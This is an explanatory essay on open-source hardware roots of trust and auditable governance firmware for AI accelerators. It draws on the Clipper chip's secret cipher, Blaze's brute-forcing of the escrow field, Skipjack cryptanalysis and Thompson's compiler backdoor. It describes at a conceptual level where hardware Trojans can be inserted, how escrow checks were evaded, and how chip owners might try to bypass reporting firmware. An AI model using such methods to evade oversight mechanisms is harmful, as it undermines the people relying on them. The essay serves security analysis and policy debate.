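# Open-source hardware roots of trust and auditable firmware for AI chip governance

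## What a root of trust is and what must be checked to trust one

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that every other security check relies on and nothing else checks. It is typically a small processor with its own memory, instructions that the factory fixes permanently in the circuits, and a secret number unique to each chip. It starts before the rest of the chip. Its main job is to make sure that the firmware, the low-level software that runs inside the chip, comes from someone entitled to supply it. *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (Google, 2025) describes a typical case, in which Google began shipping devices with bought-in roots of trust in 2009 and by 2014 had concluded that it needed its own design, partly because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source. Anyone can read the design files and firmware of an open-source root of trust.

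Roots of trust have become a political subject because the mechanism that keeps an intruder's firmware off a chip can also prevent the owner from removing a government's firmware. Governance firmware is firmware that reports or restricts a chip's location, use or configuration to satisfy a law or an agreement. Once a chip carries it, the root of trust serves somebody besides the owner, and the owner has good reason to ask what it does. Publishing the design and the firmware might or might not satisfy the owner and the owner's government. The US government failed to win that kind of trust in the 1990s for the Clipper chip, whose cipher it kept classified.

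### What governments want and what a buyer fears

AI accelerators are the specialised processors, mostly GPUs, that train and run large AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) regards them as a promising place to apply rules because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The paper describes four functions that governments might want. Location verification would let an owner show that a chip is still where its export licence allows. Verifiable reporting would let a developer prove how much computation a training run used without handing over the model. Checks on cluster configuration would establish how many accelerators work together over fast links, and could cap the number. Offline licensing would allow a chip to run only while it held a valid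 licence.

Location checks show why AI chip governance needs a root of trust. In the delay-based method, a server at a known position sends the chip a message and times the reply. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second and no signal is faster, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, the distance light covers in half that time. This limit applies to a particular chip only if no other device could have sent the reply. The chip must therefore sign the reply with a key that never leaves it, and a root of trust protects that key.

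A buyer abroad may see risks in the same functions. A chip that can prove its location can also report on its owner, and one that needs a licence can stop working without it. Designers of these mechanisms acknowledge such risks. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that turn up in export-controlled countries, and they warn that careless implementation could give governments a new means of surveillance. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, on a bill in the US Congress to require tracking of exported AI chips, argues that a mandate would suggest deepening American government control over the technology. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." That may be true, but a buyer cannot verify it from the statement alone.

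Suppose a data centre outside the United States receives several thousand American-designed accelerators with governance firmware. According to the vendor's documents, the firmware reports each chip's location once a day and does nothing else. The data centre's operator and the host country's government both want to know whether this is true.

The nearest real case is Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of its products, at "neoclouds" outside the United States (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs). The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report, describes Fleet Intelligence as a lightweight program on the customer's own servers that sends data to a cloud service managed by Nvidia, with no built-in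 GPS and no remote off-switch. The imagined case instead involves firmware inside the chip, which is harder for an owner to examine than a program on a server, and much harder to remove.

### From source code to a chip in a rack

A chip begins as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock cycle. Few firms write all of this code themselves; they buy ready-made blocks for standard functions. At this stage, a dishonest employee or block supplier could add a hidden function, and a corrupted design tool could add one without anyone at the company intending it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) names all of these dangers but studies what can happen after the design is finished.

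Software then translates the RTL into a gate list, or netlist, which records the logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of small ready-made circuits. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes an attack in which a library supplier or foundry alters the insides of selected cells without changing the RTL or the gate list, so a reviewer could read every line of both and find nothing wrong.

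Further tools place the gates and route the wires between them to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. Most chip designers don't own an advanced factory, so they send the layout file to a foundry. An attacker could change the file in transit or in the foundry's storage. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the file could do this alone by swapping one cell for another from the same library, and the normal production process would then manufacture the altered design.

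The layout is used to make the masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. People who make or handle masks can alter them. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer who has edited masks himself, writes in Bunnie Studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* that chips remain surprisingly malleable after the design has gone to the factory. The foundry can make the widest range of changes. It can redraw parts of the layout, or keep the layout and change the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. No later update can remove such a change from the silicon.

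Another company may cut the wafer into separate chips and seal each in a package, and another may solder the packages onto boards. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of tampering with sensors, describes how a dishonest assembler or maintenance worker could then replace components, add a small circuit, or reroute the copper traces on the board. Any electronic product with a similar supply chain could be tampered with in the same ways.

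The factory also gives each chip its identity. It stores a secret number in the chip, the chip derives a pair of keys from that number, and the vendor signs a certificate for the public key. Anyone who copies the secret can impersonate the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, allows the secret to be generated inside the chip, supplied by an outside machine, or produced by a combination of the two. A buyer might care a good deal which method the vendor chose, because the operator of an outside machine could keep a copy of the secret. The specification describes security during manufacture as critical but places it out of scope.

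Couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff then handle the hardware on its way to the customer. Huang adds that an attacker can cheaply target ordinary retail goods by buying a product, tampering with it, and returning it to the seller in its original box for the next customer. According to *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip with a protected area for confidential computing before it is sold.

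Publishing the design lets outsiders check only the early part of this chain. They can, at least in principle, find a backdoor in published RTL, but a change to a mask does not appear in those files. Dorschel and colleagues explain that high-resolution inspection of a finished chip usually means grinding or etching it away and photographing it under an electron microscope. A data centre operator can therefore use this method on a sample, but not on the chips it intends to use.

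### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware is easier to check than silicon because it can be hashed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Huang writes on Bunnie Studios that this property is why people trust open-source software. Experts review the code and publish its hash, and a user whose copy has the same hash knows it is the code they reviewed.

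A digital signature ties a hash to a person or an organisation. The vendor of the accelerators hashes its firmware and signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the vendor publishes. If a warehouse worker changes a single byte of the data centre's firmware, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. A valid signature shows who approved the file, but not that the file is safe, since the vendor could also sign firmware that spies on the data centre.

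The checking has to begin with something that nobody can replace. Read-only boot code serves this purpose. It is a short program that the foundry builds into the chip's circuits, so neither an attacker nor the vendor can overwrite it. If the data centre's engineers found a mistake in their accelerators' boot code, the vendor might be able to work around it in later firmware, but fixing the code itself would require new chips.

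One-time fuses hold data that differs from chip to chip, such as the secret number, or that must change later but only in one direction. A fuse is a tiny cell that an electrical pulse alters permanently. If version 4 of the firmware has a security hole that version 5 fixes, the update can burn a fuse that marks 5 as the minimum version. From then on, the chip rejects version 4 even though the vendor's signature on it is still valid.

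In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it. The read-only code checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the second, and so on. If somebody installs an unsigned reporting program as the third stage on a data centre's accelerators, the second stage will not start it.

In measured boot, each stage stores a hash of the next, called a measurement, so that others can later see what ran. If a vendor has signed two versions of its firmware, one that reports location daily and one that reports it every minute, secure boot accepts both. Measured boot records a different hash for each, so an observer who has the hash of the daily version can tell which of the two is running. A chip can combine secure and measured boot, as in the start-up sequence that CHIPS Alliance specifies, where each stage authenticates the next, measures it, and only then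 runs it.

Attestation gets that record out of the chip in a form that others can believe. The chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded. The operator sends an accelerator a fresh random number, and the accelerator returns the number with its measurements, all signed with its own key. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording. The operator also needs someone to vouch that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Flashbots describes an attestation service that holds a list of public keys collected during manufacture and issues a certificate if the key is on the list and the firmware passes. This makes the list a target for attackers. CHIPS Alliance concedes that, with version 1.0 of Caliptra alone, an attacker in the supply chain could impersonate the real device by sending the vendor its own certificate request.

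All of these checks run on the chip being checked. Huang points out that tampered hardware could therefore forge the result of a hash calculation, making bad code look identical to good code. An accelerator altered in this way could keep attesting that it runs the published firmware while running something else.

### Four questions for the buyer

The data centre therefore has four things to find out, and each calls for a different kind of evidence:

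1. Is the source public and sound?
2. Does the shipped firmware match it?
3. Does the silicon match the published design?
4. Who can change the firmware later?

Clipper failed the first of these because outsiders could not read its cipher. Someone competent also has to read the RTL and the firmware, because code that is open to everyone can still contain errors that nobody has noticed. The published source must also be complete. If the accelerator's root of trust is open but the firmware that determines what is reported is closed, the operator can learn how the root of trust works but little about how the reports are produced.

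Matching firmware to source requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The operator, or a laboratory it trusts, compiles the published source and compares the hash of the result with the hash that the accelerators attest to. A transparency log, a public append-only record of released binaries, helps guard against a vendor that might publish one version and sign another for a single customer. Both are ordinary software techniques and cost little compared with inspecting chips under an electron microscope.

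An operator can compare two copies of a firmware file in a second by hashing them, but Huang sees no "hardware hash function" that would tie the developer's intent to the particular chip in a user's possession. The available evidence for a chip is weaker, and comes from samples destroyed for inspection, electrical tests, and control over who handles the chip and where.

The last thing to check is who can change the firmware later. A chip's update authority is whoever holds the keys used to sign new firmware so that the chip will accept it. An audit of today's firmware cannot show what that authority will sign next month, or what a court or ministry may order it to sign. Buyers of ordinary accelerators face this problem too. O'Gara and colleagues note that some governance functions may need no new hardware, only a change to firmware or drivers that builds on features such as secure boot, so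 a chip that arrived without restrictions could acquire them in a routine update. Requiring the owner's signature as well as the vendor's can limit the vendor's control. The CHIPS Alliance specification calls for both on Caliptra's firmware. If the chip's maker has provided fuses for the owner's key and the chip reports that key to Caliptra, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks the owner's signature. The data centre could then refuse an update, though it would still need the vendor's signature to install one of its own.

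## The historical case: Clipper's classified cipher and what outsiders found

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and data but leave police able to decrypt them with lawful authority. Engineers use the term "exceptional access" for a built-in way for a government to reach data or control a device without the user's consent. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had designed the cipher and kept it classified, despite cryptographers' 110-year-old rule against relying on that kind of secrecy.

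### Kerckhoffs's principle

*La cryptographie militaire*, an article Auguste Kerckhoffs published in a French military journal in January 1883, set out six requirements for a military cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The principle covers everything except the key, including tables, code books and machines. Correspondents should be able to memorise the key and change it at will.

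Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. An army has to give its cipher to many officers, and even if none of them is a traitor, the enemy may capture any of them with the code book in any engagement. Commanders also cannot change their arrangements whenever they like. Kerckhoffs thought a good system must allow a change of key, but he warned armies not to count on making one during a long campaign. He thought the need for secrecy had in effect restricted encrypted messages to commanders-in-chief, because only a few people could safely hold the code book.

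Kerckhoffs also thought that armies overrated their ciphers because few of their officers studied how to break them. During the Russo-Turkish war, he recounts, an encrypted dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decrypt it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

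The principle requires a design to remain secure even if it is published but does not require publication, so an agency can keep a cipher secret and still claim to have followed the principle. The US government made this claim for Clipper.

### How Clipper kept a key for the government

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the public federal cipher of the time. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The government therefore persuaded AT&T to replace DES with Clipper, a new NSA system, and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model, which cost over $1,000. Export controls gave the government leverage over other manufacturers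 too. US law treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export strong encryption. Products containing Clipper could be exported freely, but American agencies would be able to decrypt foreign customers' calls.

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, encrypts data in 64-bit blocks by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, 32 times. It uses an 80-bit key, whereas DES used a 56-bit key.

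The government was to gain access through escrowed keys, without having to break Skipjack. Each call had its own session key, which both chips used to encrypt and decrypt. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, set at manufacture. Two federal agencies, the escrow agents, were each to hold half of a copy of the unit key, and an investigator needed both halves to reconstruct it.

At the start of a call, the sending chip transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes its 128 bits:

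- 32 bits for the chip's serial number
- 80 bits for the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key
- 16 bits for a checksum, a short value computed from other data so that a receiver can detect a change

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. Investigators who had recorded a call would use the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number. They would send that number to the escrow agents with proof of their legal authority, combine the two halves of the unit key, and decrypt the session key and then the call. To stop users from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received one that passed its checks.

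The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the scheme a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) refers to Skipjack and the method of creating the LEAF but specifies neither, because both were classified. The standard was on sale to the public, but it did not contain enough information to build or check a Clipper chip.

### Five reviewers and five weeks

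The government knew that people would hesitate to trust a secret cipher, so it invited outside experts to examine Skipjack and publish their findings. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the work of the five reviewers: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the communications company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They were outside the government, but not all were unconnected to the project, since Maher was then working on using the chip in AT&T's telephone device.

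The five reviewers had complete access to the cipher. They met from 21 to 23 June 1993 at a supercomputing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Skipjack's designer explained the algorithm and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's own attempts to break it. Other staff briefed them on the LEAF, key generation and the chip's protection against reverse engineering. The reviewers then worked separately, met again from 19 to 21 July and reported on 28 July.

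The reviewers calculated how long Skipjack would resist exhaustive search, in which an attacker tries every key. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, so there are 2^24 times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it will take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost what a search of DES's keys cost in 1993.

The reviewers also looked for shortcuts to breaking Skipjack. They used a Cray supercomputer at the NSA to test whether its output looked random and whether it was correlated with the key or the input. They tried two suspicious keys, all zeros and all ones, and found neither weak. They also found that Skipjack lacked the symmetry that halves the work of searching DES. They concluded that differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the difference spreads,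 would not beat exhaustive search. Kent and others compared Skipjack with the ciphers that the NSA used for classified data.

Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a review on the scale of the NSA's own, or of the public work on DES, would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on the agency's design and evaluation process and added some tests of their own. NSA staff helped program and run these tests. The finding that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack therefore rested largely on the NSA's account of its own care, as judged by five competent reviewers. They left the rest of the system, including the escrow arrangements, to a later report because parts were still being designed.

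### Two different reasons for secrecy

In their last conclusion, the reviewers wrote that Skipjack's internal structure had to remain classified but that its strength did not depend on this secrecy. These claims seem at first to conflict. The second is Kerckhoffs's principle, and the reviewers had a good argument for it because their whole analysis assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm, so publishing it would not help an eavesdropper read anyone's calls.

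Publishing Skipjack would, however, have helped people escape the escrow. Someone who knew the algorithm could build a device that exchanged calls with genuine Clipper telephones and had the cipher's full strength, but did not produce a proper LEAF. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) gives the same reason for the secrecy, stating that classifying the algorithm ensured that nobody could make devices that used it without the escrow feature. The secrecy protected the government's access and did not benefit the user.

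Brickell and colleagues give another reason for the secrecy. Skipjack belonged to a family of ciphers that protected classified information, and analysts who studied it might have learned the NSA's design techniques. Its classification therefore barred release to foreign nationals, so a foreign government could not have sent its own reviewer to check whether Clipper was sound.

By Kerckhoffs's test, Clipper's encryption was well designed, but the enforcement of its escrow was not, because it depended on keeping the cipher secret. Every chip sold contained the cipher, and only the tamper-resistant packaging kept buyers from reading it. If a single laboratory had extracted and published the algorithm, no change of key could have restored the secrecy.

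NIST counted 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals whose comments on the proposed standard raised concerns about the secret algorithm. Some said they could not evaluate it, and one said it had a back door. One government organisation, two industry organisations and seven individuals predicted that other countries would not accept a technology whose algorithm they did not know. These totals are a poor measure of public opinion, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals. NIST responded to the concerns about secrecy by saying that the algorithm had no trap doors or known weaknesses and that independent experts had examined it. This was probably true, but anyone who did not already trust the NSA or the five reviewers had no way to check.

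### Blaze's experiments on the escrow field

Most early criticism of Clipper was either political or required classified information, but Blaze used a device to study how the chips forced their users to send a valid LEAF.

Blaze got the device from the NSA. After agency staff briefed Bell Laboratories, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a factual summary of the meeting online with the staff's permission. The agency then invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him prototypes of a plug-in computer card. The card contained Capstone, a relative of Clipper that used the same cipher and escrow field. Blaze later wrote that, to his surprise, the agency agreed when he asked whether he could publish what he found.

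The card let him send data to the chip from his own programs and observe what it accepted. He did not open the chip or analyse the cipher. The chip rejected a valid LEAF if he flipped any single bit, and it also rejected a LEAF left over from an earlier session key. So the checksum covered the whole field and was tied to the current session.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the copy of the session key to check it. It also had no independent record of the sender's serial number. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. Whatever the checksum formula, a random 128-bit string decrypted with the family key had a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing the correct checksum.

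A user could therefore generate random fields and test them on their own chip until one passed. This would take an expected 65,536 trials. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per trial on the prototype card, which gives an average of 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes. The chance of success within that time is about 63 percent. Splitting the work among 60 cards would reduce the average to less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the resulting field and decrypt the message as normal. Investigators who decrypted the field would find a checksum that looked right, but a meaningless serial number and key.

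Blaze built a file-encryption program that did this. It worked exactly like a compliant program, except for a delay that the user would hardly notice because the search ran in the background. He considered the delay impractical for telephone calls. He also described simpler evasions for two users who both wanted to avoid the escrow, but the random search was a greater threat because only one party had to cheat.

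Blaze credits Ken Shirriff, who had already pointed out the possible weakness in the checksum in an online discussion group on 27 January 1994, before NIST approved the standard. The public field sizes were enough to raise the suspicion, but confirming it required a device because the way the chip checked the field was not public.

### NIST's reply

NIST responded on 2 June 1994, after the *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly points out that the attack left users' privacy intact. It also quotes Blaze's view that the delay was too long for a telephone call, citing the 28 minutes in his May draft, which became 42 in the August version. It argues that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something easier, such as a different encryption device. That is a reasonable defence of the checksum,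 but it concedes a common objection to Clipper as a whole, that criminals would not use it.

According to the statement, government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could nullify the access feature. Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, forwarded a more detailed technical fact sheet to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. Manufacturers at first opposed any checksum, because an error on a poor line could then block a call. They eventually accepted one provided the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took up 80 bits. The designers initially allowed 25 bits for the serial number but raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could have their own ranges, leaving 16 bits for the checksum. According to the fact sheet, this was adequate for telephones, and the NSA had already built further safeguards into the production version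 of the card.

The explanation is plausible, and Blaze's measurements support the part about telephones. He had also tested a prototype rather than the finished card. But the designers had more options than the arithmetic suggests. Blaze, crediting Bellovin with the idea, proposed including only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and giving the other 16 to the checksum, which would then have 32. Investigators could find the missing 16 bits by trial and error in a few seconds, while a cheater would need about four billion trials. The NSA may have considered this and rejected it, but nobody outside could know. Public discussion of the design before manufacture might have produced the same suggestion when it was still easy to adopt.

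### What cryptographers found after 1998

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after it had abandoned Clipper, and NIST put the description on its website. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that in "several hours of analysis" they had found an attack that would recover the key faster than exhaustive search if Skipjack had 16 rounds instead of 32. They took this as a hint that the cipher did not have a large margin of safety.

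Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported a more striking result in their note of 2 July, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Skipjack uses 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits by marking the positions where they differ. The researchers removed only three of them, in rounds 4, 16 and 17. They could then find the key from the encryptions of about 500 messages of their choice, with work equal to about a million encryptions, which a personal computer of the time could do in seconds. The attack did not apply to the real cipher, which has those three operations, but it showed how much its security depended on a few details.

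The best-known result followed within a year. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005), the full version of a 1999 paper, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir attacked Skipjack with one round removed. Their method looks for differences between two encrypted messages that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that occur unusually often.

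Skipjack splits its 64-bit block into four 16-bit words. If two inputs to round 5 differ only in their second word, their fourth words must be identical after 12 rounds. But if the outputs of round 28 differ only in their first word, the fourth words must differ at that same point, 12 rounds earlier. These results contradict each other, so the first difference never leads to the second. Any trial key that implies it did must be wrong, and the attacker can discard it. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker discards most of the 2^80 keys and tries the rest one at a time.

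The attack still takes work equal to about 2^78 encryptions, a quarter of an exhaustive search, and it needs at least 17 billion chosen messages and over two million terabytes of memory. It fails against the full 32 rounds, because each pair of messages then eliminates far fewer keys and the elimination takes longer than trying every key. The attack therefore did not overturn the five reviewers' judgement of the full cipher. The public analysts measured how close the cipher came to failing, which the 1993 report had not done. The NSA may have known this margin precisely and chosen it, but the public had no way to learn it before 1998.

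Outside cryptographers also made mistakes. A second group, which included Lars Knudsen and David Wagner, published attacks on up to 28 rounds, but in 2001 the cryptographer Louis Granboulan found that several of them did not work. He could check the attacks because their details were published, whereas outsiders could not check the tests that the NSA had run on its own computers in 1993.

### Whether governance firmware has a reason to be secret

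Clipper's critics had worried most about its cipher, Skipjack, which held up. The published flaw was in the escrow protocol, and an outsider found it by experimenting on a device. Publishing Skipjack alone would not have exposed that flaw. Secrecy kept the public from properly checking either the cipher or the protocol, and it deprived the government of free testing of the escrow mechanism, which mattered mainly to the government.

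Secrecy contributed to Clipper's failure but does not fully explain it. Blaze believes that the scheme would have failed even with a sound escrow mechanism. The database of unit keys was a tempting target, and software was becoming able to encrypt for almost nothing. Secrecy made it harder for Clipper to compete with software, because a classified cipher could only be sold inside tamper-resistant hardware. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the system. NIST withdrew the standard in October 2015. *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports that the official reason was that Skipjack was no longer approved for government use.

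Opponents of AI chip rules now cite Clipper as a warning. The two cases are similar in that a device enforces a third party's interests against the person who possesses it. Blaze observed that once the chips were in use, the wiretapper could do little to protect its interests, because it took no active part in the call and depended entirely on what the chip would accept. A government that relies on firmware in a foreign data centre is in much the same position.

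The main reason for Clipper's secrecy, however, does not seem to apply to AI chips. Anyone who learned the Skipjack algorithm could use its strong encryption without the escrow. The benefit of an AI accelerator is computation, which nobody can obtain by reading the program that reports the chip's location. An owner who has read the program might write a version without the reporting, but secure boot would reject it because it would lack a valid signature. The mechanism then depends on the secrecy of the vendor's signing key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows. The second reason, protecting classified techniques, has no obvious counterpart either, since designers can build location reports and licences from public hash functions and signature schemes.

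Some better arguments for secrecy remain. An owner who studies the source might find a bug that lets unsigned code run, and then use it to remove the reporting. This is a serious concern, but Blaze found his flaw without any source code, so secrecy only partly protects against people who have the device. A vendor may also want to hide the rest of the accelerator from competitors. That is a commercial reason to keep the other parts of the chip closed, but it has little to do with a small reporting program.

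The most difficult case would be firmware that looks for signs of forbidden use, such as traffic typical of a very large training run. An owner who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. Designers could reduce this problem by publishing the method and keeping only a changeable value secret, such as the random times at which the chip takes its measurements. If a government insisted on hiding the rule itself, the data centre's operator would again have to trust someone else's account of what the chip was monitoring.

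## Theory: when publishing a design improves security and what it cannot prove

Publishing governance firmware helps owners who want to switch off its reporting find a bug that lets them do so, but it also helps reviewers find the same bug and tell the vendor. People have long argued over which effect is larger. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, proved that they are equal under certain assumptions.

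### Anderson's symmetry result

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Testers find the easy bugs first, so the remaining bugs get harder to find. After *t* hours of testing, the chance of finding another bug in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

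Hiding the source makes bugs harder to find, say by a factor of λ. An attacker's hour then achieves only 1/λ as much. But the testers had the same handicap, so their *t* hours removed only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would have with the source. The attacker's chance per hour is therefore the same as for an open system:

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. Suppose λ is 5, *K* is 1 and testers spend 10,000 hours on a program. If the source is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find one of the remaining bugs. If it is closed, testing is five times slower, so the testers do the equivalent of 2,000 hours' work. An attacker with the source would then need 2,000 hours to find a bug, but one without it needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours again.

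The proof assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical analysis, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that the vendor fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real systems were like this. He wanted the result to draw attention to the differences that favour one side.

Slow repairs favour attackers. Anderson reports that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and that many customers reasonably put off installing fixes. Once a new type of attack is published, anyone can search open-source code for places where it works, and may find one well before a fix arrives. Nobody can repair read-only boot code in a finished chip, which is a strong reason to publish the code before manufacture, while its designers can still fix the flaws reviewers find.

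Bugs can also be related, so finding one leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After the first published attacks in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed this testing until banks already depended on the devices.

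Large programs favour attackers for another reason. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug, and finding any one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having removed the one the attacker uses. A root of trust is much smaller than an operating system, so defenders have a better chance of finding most of its bugs.

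In the model, every bug is an accident. But a vendor or government that plants a backdoor already knows where it is, so hiding the source slows down only the people trying to find it. The symmetry result is therefore a poor argument for closed governance firmware, because a foreign buyer most fears a deliberate act by the supplier.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

*New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the computer security experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military's cliché that loose lips sink ships. Swire built a model to explain when each is right. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the model rates the relevant factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. One factor, *L*, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

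Attackers who can try repeatedly and see the result each time, as Blaze could with Clipper's escrow field, soon discover what the defender was hiding. The owner of several thousand accelerators could experiment in the same way with a location check or a licence. For surveillance, however, Swire's model gives secrecy a high value. If firmware monitors for forbidden training runs without showing the owner what it has detected, the owner learns little from each attempt to evade it, which is an argument for keeping the detection threshold secret.

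Swire concluded that there was no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not notice when somebody hacks their computer. A chip's owner may likewise never learn from experience that the chip is leaking data, and so has more need to inspect it.

Vendors also consider competition when deciding whether to publish a design. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire argues that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments, of security and of competitive advantage. Because a vendor may keep firmware closed for competitive reasons, closed firmware is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

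### Thompson's compiler

Anderson and Swire both ask who benefits from seeing the source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that the source may not reveal what a computer is running. His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into the binary instructions a machine executes.

He began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra text.

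Next he showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. The C compiler is written in C. Suppose its developers want it to recognise `\v` as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary handles `\v` correctly, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. The number is now gone from the source, but every later version of the compiler gets it from the binary used to compile that version.

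Thompson combined these two ideas in an attack:

1. He adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a password of his choice.
2. He adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever somebody compiles it.
3. He compiles this source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler and deletes both additions from the source.

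Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. If they recompile the compiler as a precaution, the corrupted binary puts the additions back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. He added that he could have planted the bug in another program that handles programs, or even in a chip's microcode, where a well-made bug would be almost impossible to detect.

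Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea of the trusting-trust attack to Karger and Schell's 1974 security study of the Multics operating system. He also reports that Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Laboratories, and that the group never detected it. In *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi contradicts this, writing that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. In both accounts, nobody found the attack by reading source code.

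A reproducible build is not enough by itself to expose a corrupted compiler, because everyone who compiles an accelerator's firmware with that compiler gets the same corrupted binary, and the hashes match.

### Diverse double-compiling

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a remedy, which is to check the suspect compiler with an unrelated one. David A. Wheeler named this method diverse double-compiling, and his *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) works it out in detail.

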